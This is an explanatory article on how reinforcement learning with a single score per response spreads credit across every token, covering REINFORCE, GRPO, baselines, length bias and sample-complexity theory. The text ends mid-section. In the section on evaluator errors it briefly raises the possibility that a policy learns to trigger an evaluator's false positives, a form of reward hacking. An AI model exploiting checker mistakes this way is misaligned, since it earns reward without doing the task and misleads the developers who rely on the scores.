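# Credit diffusion and evaluator error in reinforcement learning with whole-response scores

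## How one score for a whole response trains every token

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, an evaluator scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn raw language models into assistants and to train models that work through mathematics and programming problems at length. In much of this training, the evaluator scores only the complete response, and the algorithm applies that score equally to every word or action in it, whether that part helped, did harm or made no difference. This spreading of one score across the whole response is credit diffusion, which research papers mostly call uniform or coarse credit assignment.

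### Policies that act on text

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given a prompt (a question or an instruction), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The finished text is the response.

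*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches these steps to the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives each possible next token a probability. An episode is one complete run from the prompt to the end of the response.

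A robot that follows instructions fits the same description. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on models of images and text. The policy it describes receives a prompt such as "open the drawer" and, at each time step, an observation such as a camera image, and then chooses an action. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), each action consists of seven numbers, six for the change in the arm's position and orientation and one for the gripper. The writing model and the robot are both language-conditioned policies, meaning that they choose actions based on a text. The robot's surroundings can behave unpredictably, whereas text changes only by the addition of the chosen token, but the training mathematics below covers both cases because the physics of the robot's surroundings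 does not depend on the policy's parameters.

### Who gives the score, and why it comes late

The evaluator is whatever produces the score. For mathematics, it is often a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. For code, it may be a set of tests, and for structured output, a parser (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). These checkers usually return 1 or 0.

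Open-ended requests have no stored answer, so developers often train a reward model instead. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher number. A second language model can also judge responses by following written instructions. The training judge in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) was explicitly instructed not to reward length, which suggests that judges tend to do so. Sometimes the evaluator is a person. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor watches a robot and labels each episode a success or a failure when it ends.

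All of these can in principle score parts of a response, but they mostly score the whole because the qualities people want often depend on the whole. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that helpfulness, a valid solution and passing tests are often properties of the full sequence and can't be computed until it is complete. Half a program, for example, passes no tests. Jang adds that when developers try to define rewards for single tokens, they often specify them badly and lose much of the benefit.

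Evaluators also make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a wrong response that the evaluator rewards, such as a program with a bug that the tests miss. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects, for instance because the checker treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers.

### The basic update

Call the prompt x, the response y, its tokens y₁ to yₙ, and the policy π. Since the policy picks tokens one after another, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) so as to raise some quantity fastest. For the log-probability of a response it is

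∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

with one term for each token. A step in this direction makes the response more likely, and a step the opposite way makes it less likely.

The score then decides the direction and the size of the step. If R is the score and b a reference level, the baseline, then

update = learning rate × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

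*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) includes a version of the REINFORCE algorithm for delayed scores, in which a network runs for k time steps and receives a single reinforcement value at the end. Each weight changes by that value minus a baseline, multiplied by a sum over the k steps, so the same number scales every step's term. Credit diffusion has therefore been part of the method from the start, and it carries over to language-model training.

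The baseline b, a typical score, reduces noise. With scores of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong responses would cause no change and right ones would all make their tokens more likely. Subtracting b from the score R gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected. The subtraction does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the gradients of their logarithms, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. They still sum to zero when multiplied by a baseline that does not depend on the token drawn.

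Williams also proved that, for a suitable baseline and a uniform learning rate, the average update points exactly along the gradient of the expected score. If a filler phrase has no effect on success, for example, the algorithm makes it more likely after right responses and less likely after wrong ones, and over enough samples these changes cancel. So if the scores are correct, spreading one score across every token does not bias the direction of learning. It does add noise, which can grow steeply with the length of the response.

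Jang shows that when the only score comes at the end, treating each token as a separate action gives the same updates as treating the whole response as one action. The reward still to come is the same final score, R, at every token, so separating the tokens does not make the credit more precise.

### GRPO and uniform credit

Something has to supply the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for this work, trains a second network for the purpose. This network is a value function, an estimate of the final score to be expected from a given point in the response, and it is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed to do without it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), the evaluator scores them all, and each response gets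 the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the score of response i, μ the average score of the group and σ its standard deviation. Under what *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token of response i then takes Aᵢ as its own advantage.

The full GRPO objective also divides each response's sum by its number of tokens, limits how far one round of updates can move any token's probability, and penalises drift from a reference model. None of these parts measures whether a token contributed to the result.

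Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm does not discount later rewards, every token position in a response gets the same advantage. All intermediate rewards are zero, so the total reward from any position onwards is the final score. GRPO subtracts a baseline from this score to get the advantage, and it computes that baseline once for the group and uses it at every position. The advantage therefore cannot depend on the position, so GRPO can rank the responses in a group but not the tokens within a response.

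The theorem concerns the estimate that GRPO uses, but the true contributions of tokens vary. The exact advantage of a token is the chance of success just after it minus the chance just before it. For example, a policy might solve a problem a quarter of the time. In one response, it might start with a good idea, make a mistake, correct it and finish correctly.

| Stretch of the response | Chance of success before → after | Exact advantage | What a uniform rule assigns to each token |
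|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening idea | 0.25 → 0.80 | +0.55 | +0.75 |
| Slip | 0.80 → 0.10 | −0.70 | +0.75 |
| Repair | 0.10 → 0.90 | +0.80 | +0.75 |
| Final steps | 0.90 → 1.00 | +0.10 | +0.75 |

The exact advantages add up to 0.75, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.25. The uniform rule gets the total for the response right but assigns all of it to every token, so the slip that nearly made the response fail gets the same positive multiplier as the repair that corrected it. These figures leave out GRPO's division by σ.

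### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose the policy attempts this problem eight times and gets two right answers and six wrong ones, and the checker makes no errors. The average score μ is 2/8, or 0.25. The population standard deviation, which Bay and Yearick use, as do Shen and colleagues, is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58, apart from rounding, so the group's advantages sum to zero.

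Every token of the two right responses carries +1.73, including restatements of the question, false starts and any mistakes the response later corrected. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which deals with reasoning about video, lists hedging phrases, transitional filler and repeated text among the stretches that absorb the signal. Every token of the six wrong responses carries −0.58, even where the reasoning was sound until the last line. *R³L* (2026) argues that a failure at the final step suppresses the correct reasoning before it. Using several rewards at once blurs credit further. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), the choice of a single column decides whether the response earns its execution reward, but the penalty for a wrong choice spreads over all the tokens, where credit from the other rewards can outweigh it.

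Every token gets the same multiplier, but the tokens' probabilities change by different amounts. If the policy was almost certain to write a token, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero and the update barely changes its probability. Probabilities change most where the policy could easily have written something else, which includes turning points in an argument as well as arbitrary choices of wording.

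Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong scores and ignoring the length division and the limits on step size, the GRPO update for a prompt equals σ times a difference: the average gradient of the right responses minus the average gradient of the wrong ones. Whatever contributes equally to both averages cancels out. The update keeps the steps that separated success from failure, along with any other differences between the right and wrong responses. With only two right responses and six wrong ones, many of those differences will be due to chance.

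If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, σ is zero and the prompt produces no update. A policy with a 25% chance of answering correctly will produce a unanimous group about 10% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

### How long the responses are

DeepSeekMath capped its responses at 1,024 tokens, but reasoning models now produce much longer ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics such as the AIME 2025 contest, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000. Policies that use tools over many turns produce even longer episodes.

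Other work from 2026 gives figures in the same range. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens wrote about 12,100 on average before reinforcement learning and 7,700 after it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used a cap of 16,000 tokens, and fewer than a tenth of responses exceeded it at the start of training. The advertised context window is a poor guide to response length. One Qwen3 model has a window of 262,144 tokens, but according to *Reasoning Cache* (2026) its reasoning almost never runs past 16,000.

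Training can make responses shorter or longer. Average length fell in *GlyphBench*. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept growing unless something limited them, even on easy questions that the model had answered perfectly at its first attempt. In that work, doubling the response window from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but raised reward only marginally.

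The eight responses in the example have 10,000 tokens each, which makes 80,000 token choices in total. The checker marks each response right or wrong, and training uses those eight marks to adjust all 80,000 choices.

### Two claims about credit diffusion

One claim is that spreading a single score over a response hides which decisions mattered. This would be true even with a perfect evaluator, because the score doesn't contain that information. How much this matters in practice is much less clear. Updates in the wrong direction cancel out over many samples, and DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark tested after training with GRPO. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, which leaves open whether it works at 20,000 tokens.

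The other claim is that small evaluator errors can then dominate learning. A false positive gives every token of a wrong response a positive multiplier, and because GRPO compares responses within a group, it also changes the advantages of the responses that the evaluator scored correctly. More samples may average out random errors, but not a mistake the evaluator makes every time, which will keep pushing the policy in the same direction. Whether small errors outweigh the true differences between responses depends on how large those differences are and on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

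## Theory: how much noise one score puts on each token

The mathematics explains why giving every token the same multiplier can work, as DeepSeekMath's results show, and why it can take a very large number of responses.

### Why the average update is right

When the policy draws a token in the middle of a response, the earlier tokens are already fixed, so whatever they add to the final score is a constant for that token. This constant acts like a baseline and has no effect on the average update. The token may influence later tokens, and that influence belongs in its credit. The rest of what happens later is chance, which averages out over many responses.

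He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use this reasoning to argue that developers can do without token-level scores. They suppose that every token has an unobservable true reward, and that the score of the whole response is the sum of these rewards. Ideally, training would multiply a token's gradient by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. Multiplying by the whole score adds only the rewards of earlier tokens, which contribute zero on average, so the average update is the same. They call this result the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. They conclude that PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms can already learn token-level differences, and that developers should concentrate on improving the whole-response score. For example, if a program can detect a faulty intermediate step, developers can subtract a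 penalty from the total and in theory lose nothing.

The assumption that token rewards add up to the score is weaker than it looks, because any final score equals the starting chance of success plus a sum of exact advantages like those in the earlier table. Requiring the score to be correct is a much stronger condition.

The main reply to this argument is that an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. He and colleagues count an algorithm as capable of "token-level modeling" if its average update is correct, even if its estimate is far off in almost every sample. They accept that GRPO's version has "an apparent margin of error". They also expect smoother learning from methods that use a different baseline at each position, since a response that has gone well so far should have a higher baseline than one that has already gone wrong. Their own method, TRePO, has the policy generate several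 new continuations from selected points and credits each token with the resulting change in the average score. TRePO still relies on whole-response scores, but it needs many more of them. The theorem therefore shows that whole-response scores are enough given enough responses, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

### A token's own credit and the credit of other tokens

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, separate the useful part of a token's update from the rest. They assume that the advantage A of a response is a sum of contributions a₁ to a_T, one for each of its T tokens. The update for token t is then

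aₜ ∇ log πₜ + (sum of all the other contributions) × ∇ log πₜ

where πₜ is the probability that the policy gave to token t. They call the second term "aliased credit". The split is a device for analysis, since nobody observes the contributions, but for a score that arrives at the end the exact advantages fit the description.

In the earlier table, the slip had an exact advantage of −0.70. The other three stretches add up to +1.45, so the slip gets +0.75 in total and becomes more likely. The repair had an exact advantage of +0.80 and the other stretches add up to −0.05, so its total of +0.75 happens to be nearly right.

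When scores are right-or-wrong, we can estimate the typical size of the aliased credit. If the policy succeeds a quarter of the time, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.433, however long the response is. The variances of the exact advantages add up to the variance of the score. If 10,000 tokens share that variance equally, each one typically changes the chance of success by 0.433 divided by the square root of 10,000, or about 0.4 percentage points. The other tokens together typically contribute about 43 points, so the aliased credit is about a hundred times larger than the token's own.

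If a filler token has no effect on the result, its whole update is aliased credit, which raises or lowers its probability more or less at random in any finite training run.

In one control experiment, Li, Kang and colleagues multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. This leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and raises the noise, relative to the signal, by about a third. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 51.1 with random weights and 51.3 with ordinary GRPO. A mathematics-specialised model of the same size scored 56.8 against 57.3, and a smaller one scored 47.8 either way. So a moderate increase in noise did little harm, at least with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The experiment can't show how much removing most of the noise would help.

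### A response made of T choices

To see how the noise depends on length, suppose a response consists of T independent choices, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score R is their sum. The evaluator computes R without error; any error would add one more random term. The policy should learn to choose +1 every time.

To estimate the effect of choice t, multiply the score by the choice itself, cₜ. Apart from a constant factor, REINFORCE does the same. Since cₜ × cₜ is always 1,

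R × cₜ = 1 + cₜ × (sum of the other T − 1 choices)

The 1 is the choice's own credit and the rest is aliased credit. The other choices are independent and average zero, so the estimate has the correct mean of 1 and a variance of T − 1. After N responses, the standard error is the square root of (T − 1)/N. The true effect is two standard errors from zero when N is 4(T − 1), which is about 400 responses for 100 choices and about 40,000 for 10,000 choices.

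A plain baseline doesn't help here, because the average score is already zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

With 100 choices, a single response pushes a given choice the right way 50% of the time and the wrong way 42% of the time. In the remaining 8%, the score is zero and nothing changes. With 10,000 choices and a group of 64 responses, the size used for DeepSeekMath, the standard error is 12.5 while the true effect is still 1. About 53% of the choices move in the right direction and 47% in the wrong one. The policy still gets better on average, because slightly more choices improve than worsen and all 10,000 are updated from the same responses. Training can make progress long before the effect of a particular choice reaches two standard errors, the threshold for being fairly sure about that choice.

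A value function that tracked the running total could remove some of the noise by subtracting what earlier choices contributed, leaving only the noise from later ones. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same saving for tokens with separate rewards, where counting only the rewards still to come roughly halves the reward noise over the response. If the evaluator scored each choice separately and training used only that score for that choice, the noise would disappear and one response would be enough.

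### When every step has to be right

In the T-choices example, a mistake lowers the score by a fixed amount and doesn't affect the value of the other choices. In many tasks, a mistake does more damage. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of school-level word problems in which each problem uses the answer to the one before. The evaluator checks only the last answer, so a response normally has to get every problem right to score at all.

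Their analysis asks how well such a score can teach one step of the chain. Let q be the chance of getting that step right once the earlier steps are right, u the chance that all the earlier steps are right, and v the chance that all the later ones are. If an earlier or later step fails, the score is zero whatever happens at this step. The average update is therefore proportional to u × v, and the square of its size to u²v². In long chains, the variance over N responses is roughly proportional to uv/(qN). Dividing the first by the second gives

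signal-to-noise ratio ≈ N × u × q × v

The product u × q × v is the chance that the whole chain is right, so the ratio is proportional to N times the success rate. If each step has a fixed chance of failing, the success rate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of responses needed grows exponentially.

| Number of steps | Responses needed for two standard errors when the score is a sum | Share of responses that score when every step must be right, at 99% per step |
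|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 90% |
| 100 | 396 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3,996 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 39,996 | practically none |

Motwani and colleagues also derive how much noise reduces the improvement an update can guarantee. With the best step size, the guaranteed improvement is S/(1 + S) times that of a noise-free update, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. In the T-choices example, S is N/(T − 1). With 10,000 choices, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.6% of the noise-free value for 64 responses and reaches 80% for 40,000.

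Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model fit the analysis. The model initially solved 3.57% of five-problem chains. Training only on chains of that length lowered the rate to 1.49%, while training on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five raised it to 9.82% with the same amount of computation. The model solves short chains often enough to get a training signal, and learning them helps it solve longer chains more often.

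Per-step accuracy is also a poor guide to the strength of the signal. The model solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains and about 39% of five-problem chains. It solved 35.06% of the two-problem chains and 3.57% of the five-problem chains, so at five problems the signal was about eleven times weaker than it would have been with independent errors. The derivation allows for this by giving each depth its own success rate. But it also assumes that separate parameters control each depth, which isn't true of a language model, where almost all parameters affect every token.

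### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues trace the noise in real training runs to two causes. The random part of a response's gradient grows with length like a random walk, and any randomness in the final score affects every token.

How fast the total noise grows with response length depends on the kind of score. Jang said in a podcast that it grows with the square of the length, and his correction keeps this as a worst case, in which the gradient terms of all tokens vary together. With scores of 0 and 1 and responses drawn from the current policy, the noise grows at most linearly if each token's gradient stays within a fixed size. This is because gradients at different positions are uncorrelated before the score multiplies them, and multiplying by 0 or 1 can't make their sum larger. In the T-choices example, the noise grows with the square of the length because the scores also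 get larger as the response gets longer.

Li, Xu and colleagues replace GRPO's plain average with a baseline that gives more weight to responses with large gradients, since these add the most noise. For each response, they sum the squared size of each token's gradient up to position t and call the total the realized energy. The baseline at t is the group's average score, weighted by each response's realized energy at t.

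Suppose in the group with two right and six wrong responses, each right response has an energy of 100 at token 500 and each wrong one has 300. The baseline, which is the weighted average, is then 200/2,000, or 0.1, instead of 0.25. Before any division by σ, the advantages at that position are +0.9 for right responses and −0.1 for wrong ones. If the energies are 1,200 and 800 by token 3,000, the baseline is 0.33 and the advantages are +0.67 and −0.33.

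Calculating the exact gradient for every token would take too much computation, so Li, Xu and colleagues estimate its squared size from the policy's output probabilities. The estimate is 1 minus twice the probability of the chosen token, plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. It is close to zero when the policy was almost certain of its choice, and 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

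They tested the method on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. In runs with ordinary baselines, the gradient often surged after hundreds of steps and performance collapsed, whereas runs with the new baseline stayed stable. The best scores reached during training were:

| Method | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2024, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | AIME 2024, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
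| GRPO | 25.31 | 31.35 | 18.54 | 27.60 |
| One energy-weighted baseline per group | 30.10 | 33.13 | 21.15 | 30.63 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.31 | 37.29 | 28.13 | 41.46 |

Groups of 4 responses did about as well as groups of 32 while generating 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with them. This is good evidence that gradient noise limits training in practice. Using a separate baseline for each position helped less consistently. A single energy-weighted baseline did almost as well on AIME 2025 without tools, but the separate baselines added between 4 and 11 points on the other three tests. These are all peak scores, so they don't show where each run ended up.

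The method's advantages differ from token to token only because the baseline changes with position. A mistake and its correction still get the same final score, and the formula doesn't measure which of them helped. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore overstate what the method does when they describe it as assigning credit precisely.

The derivation of optimality also relies on the approximations that gradients at different positions tend to point the same way and that responses to one prompt have similar amounts of energy still to come. The paper's own measurements fit the second assumption poorly, since responses that were low in energy at one point often overtook the others later. In another measurement, the longer responses within a group had less total energy, which complicates the link between length and noise. A long response can add little noise if many of its tokens are near-certain.

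### Dividing by the length of the response

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that GRPO introduces a bias by dividing each response's update by its number of tokens. Sampling more responses can't remove this bias.

Two wrong responses from the group of eight each have an advantage of −0.58. If one has 500 tokens, each of its tokens gets −0.58/500, or −0.00116. If the other has 5,000 tokens, each gets −0.000116. Both responses are equally wrong, but training pushes each token of the longer one down only a tenth as hard. Among right responses, each token of a shorter one gets a larger push upwards.

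The cancellation argument fails here because the length depends on the tokens the policy draws. If we treat the baseline as fixed, the divided update raises the average of (R − b)/length instead of the average score. This quantity is positive for a correct response and gets larger as the response gets shorter. It is negative for a wrong response but gets closer to zero as the response gets longer, so the update favors long wrong responses over short ones.

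The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. Every token of both wrong responses then gets the same push, as in the basic update, so the 5,000-token response has ten times as much total influence as the 500-token one. The correction removes the bias but gives long responses a larger share of the noise. The division by σ gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and Dr. GRPO drops that too.

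Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that it may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept growing during training, and finds the same division in many open-source versions of PPO. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on right and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which is consistent with the bias. In a small sample of 100 school-level problems in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew only slightly under GRPO, from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212.

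*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO because right and wrong responses roughly balance within each update. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole responses instead of single tokens. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), removing the length bias left the main performance trends unchanged. The range of lengths may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* links dividing by response length to unstable training in a Qwen3 model whose responses to the same prompt varied widely in length, while a model with more even lengths trained stably.

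### How real text differs from these examples

The T-choices example probably overstates the noise in ordinary text, because most tokens either are nearly certain or affect only the wording. If only 100 of 10,000 choices affect the score, each of those 100 needs about 400 responses instead of 40,000. The same scores still push the other 9,900 in random directions.

Real steps also depend on each other. After a mistake, sound reasoning may still fail to reach the right answer, and a later correction can make the mistake harmless. The T-choices example leaves out both effects. The chain analysis includes the first but not the second, so it is too pessimistic for a policy that often notices and fixes its own mistakes.

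Shared parameters can help because a language model doesn't have to learn each choice separately. Evidence for a habit such as checking a calculation can come from thousands of prompts. But sharing can also hurt, because random updates to filler tokens change parameters that also affect the important tokens.

The cancellation argument holds only if the responses come from the policy being updated. In practice, a different policy may have generated them, and Li, Xu and colleagues note that this mismatch adds bias. Computing the baseline from the same group of responses adds another bias, which they call negligible because it shrinks as the group grows, though that reason is weaker for groups of four.

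The figure of 40,000 responses applies to one way of using the scores, and another method can need fewer. Someone who recorded all 10,000 choices and the total score for each of about 10,000 responses could solve a system of linear equations to find the exact effect of every choice.

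## Theory: whether outcome-only scoring must cost more data

The usual gradient estimate is noisy, but a better method might learn more from the same scores. Statistical learning theory studies how many scored episodes even the best possible method would need. Its results on whole-response scores seem to conflict. Some theorems show that these scores are nearly as good as a score for every step, while others show that learning from them takes exponentially more data on some problems.

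If H is the number of steps, a polynomial data requirement grows like a fixed power of H, such as H³, and an exponential one grows like 2^H. For 100 steps, H³ is a million and 2^H is about 10³⁰.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They assume that each score is the sum of unobserved rewards for the steps, and that the true reward function belongs to a known set of candidates. Their method picks the candidate whose step rewards best add up to the recorded scores. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. When someone uses the fitted rewards to predict a new policy's average score, the error is at most of the order of

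H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidates) / number of episodes)

C measures coverage, or how well the recorded episodes include what the new policy would do. Each pair of state and action has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by the same probability for the policy that collected the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the state records only the step number. The policy that generated the data chose at random, and the new policy always goes left. At each step, the new policy goes left with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the data, so C is 2. The same ratio for whole episodes is 2²⁰, about a million. Many earlier analyses relied on the whole-episode ratio, which made whole-response scores seem to require exponentially more data.

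The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A wrong reward function could give one step too much and another too little, so that it matches the recorded totals but gives the wrong total for a policy that combines the steps differently. Jia and colleagues rule this out with the Markov property, which means the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Given the state, the errors before it and the errors after it are independent, so they can't reliably cancel. If the totals fit well, the error accumulated on the way to any commonly visited state must therefore be nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often.

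Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of episodes needed grows as H⁴ with totals, compared with H³ with step rewards. At 100 steps, totals therefore need roughly 100 times as many episodes. Ren and Xie also prove that no method using totals can improve on H⁴ in general. Their hard case has two actions per step and no uncertainty about what follows an action, so the extra episodes are needed entirely because the rewards are added together. The extra factor of H matches the T-choices example, where the data needed was also proportional to the number of choices.

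Another option is to generate new continuations, as TRePO does, and turn the estimated chances of success into step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages work as step rewards, while the chances of success can fail. Suppose the starting chance is 0.4. One route has chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 after its three steps, and another has 0.9 after each. Adding up the chances gives 2.0 and 2.7, so the second route scores higher even though it ends with a lower chance of success. Adding up the changes at each step, which are the advantages, gives 0.6 and 0.5 and ranks the routes correctly.

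### When the policy collects its own data

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a policy that explores. It replaces C with coverability, the best coverage that a single data distribution could give all the policies under consideration. The number of episodes needed grows as coverability times H³.

Their algorithm guesses the step rewards and the value function together. It favours guesses that promise a high score and still fit the earlier totals, and then tries the policy that the guess recommends. Fitting the rewards first can leave the learner stuck, as a two-step example shows:

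| | First step, either action | Second step, action A | Second step, action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong candidate | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Under the true rewards, A gives a total of 0.40 and B gives 0.39. A learner that starts with the wrong candidate chooses B, gets the 0.39 it predicted, and never tries A.

The joint method avoids this problem and needs fewer episodes, but its optimisation is computationally inefficient, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They give a simpler version for problems where each action has a predictable result, as adding a token to a text does.

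### Problems where the total hides the answer

The exponential results come from scores that give no information until the policy is almost entirely right. Ren and Xie consider an episode that scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If success requires one hidden sequence of H two-way choices, random choices find it with probability 1/2^H. With 20 steps and 100,000 recorded episodes, their bound implies that, in the worst case, any method's success rate is on average at least 20 percentage points below the best policy's. With a reward for each step, one episode would reveal the whole sequence.

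Chen and colleagues need only two steps for an exponential gap. The policy chooses a direction a from a long list of candidates in d dimensions, and one of them, v, is the hidden target. The second state records the choice. The average rewards are

first step: (1 + a·v + bonus)/3

second step: (1 − a·v)/3

where a·v measures how similar the two directions are and the bonus is zero unless a equals v. In the total, the similarity terms cancel and leave (2 + bonus)/3. Every wrong choice averages 2/3, however close it is, so the learner has to try the candidates one by one. With 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million candidates. The second reward alone would reveal the similarity, and a learner that saw it would need a number of episodes that grows only as d².

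This exact cancellation is contrived. The step rewards also contain some information about v that the total lacks, so whoever supplied them would need to know it.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

When the state records only the step number, the hidden sequence has good coverage, since C is 2. But the theorem of Jia and colleagues requires the score to be a sum of separate step rewards, and here it is not. If the state also records whether every choice so far was right, the score meets this requirement, because the last step can carry the whole reward. However, random choices complete the sequence without a mistake in only one of every 2^H episodes on average, so the change raises C from 2 to 2^H.

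Language models are in the second situation. The state is the entire text so far, so any score can be written as a sum of step rewards. But covering the last state means covering the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-level training their measure essentially reduces to the whole-episode ratio. Small changes to a policy can make this ratio large. If a new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the ratio for that response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

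This doesn't prove that whole-response scores are worse for text, because standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same C and weaken too. A language model can avoid the problem only if it treats many different texts as equivalent, such as two wordings of the same argument.

### How the signal from early steps fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) builds this equivalence into its analysis. The states are the logical contents of partial solutions, and different partial solutions can lead to similar continuations. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between two starting points, the signal about step t in an H-step solution shrinks at least as fast as η^(H−t). The number of samples needed to evaluate an early step therefore grows exponentially with its distance from the end.

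Emadi's worked example is a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 tested wafers, η of 0.85 and a signal strength of 0.2. Final tests can evaluate stages up to about 47 steps from the end. At this η, evaluating stages ten steps further back takes about five times as many wafers. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 steps, so final tests are enough for all 50 stages.

Generating more responses from the same starting point helps only a little when their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number provides at most as much information as ten independent responses. Emadi recommends intermediate checks, spaced evenly if every stage loses signal at the same rate. Emadi also says that the result of Jia and colleagues does not apply to the paper's setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with H.

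A weak signal can also mean that the choice hardly matters for the current policy, because a good and a bad opening lead to almost the same chance of success. In a chain where every step must be right and each succeeds 99% of the time, a mistake with 100 steps to go lowers the chance of success from 37% to zero, which is easy to detect. A weak signal does more harm when an opening would help a stronger policy but the current one never follows up on it.

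In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a smaller gap. For chains of n steps, step labels reduce the data needed by a factor of order n/log n. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, that is about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. The claim requires that no steps be redundant. For example, a label on a step that restates an earlier one adds no information. This gap is polynomial, so it is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues.

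### Learning to judge steps from final verdicts

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to judge steps without being given step labels. Its method, TIPS, trains an evaluator that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution. GRPO rewards only the correctness of the verdict and applies the same advantage to every token, including the step labels. Training should therefore reinforce checking the steps if doing so leads to better verdicts.

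They support this with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the correctness of the steps:

information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the verdict − uncertainty due to verdict errors − uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known

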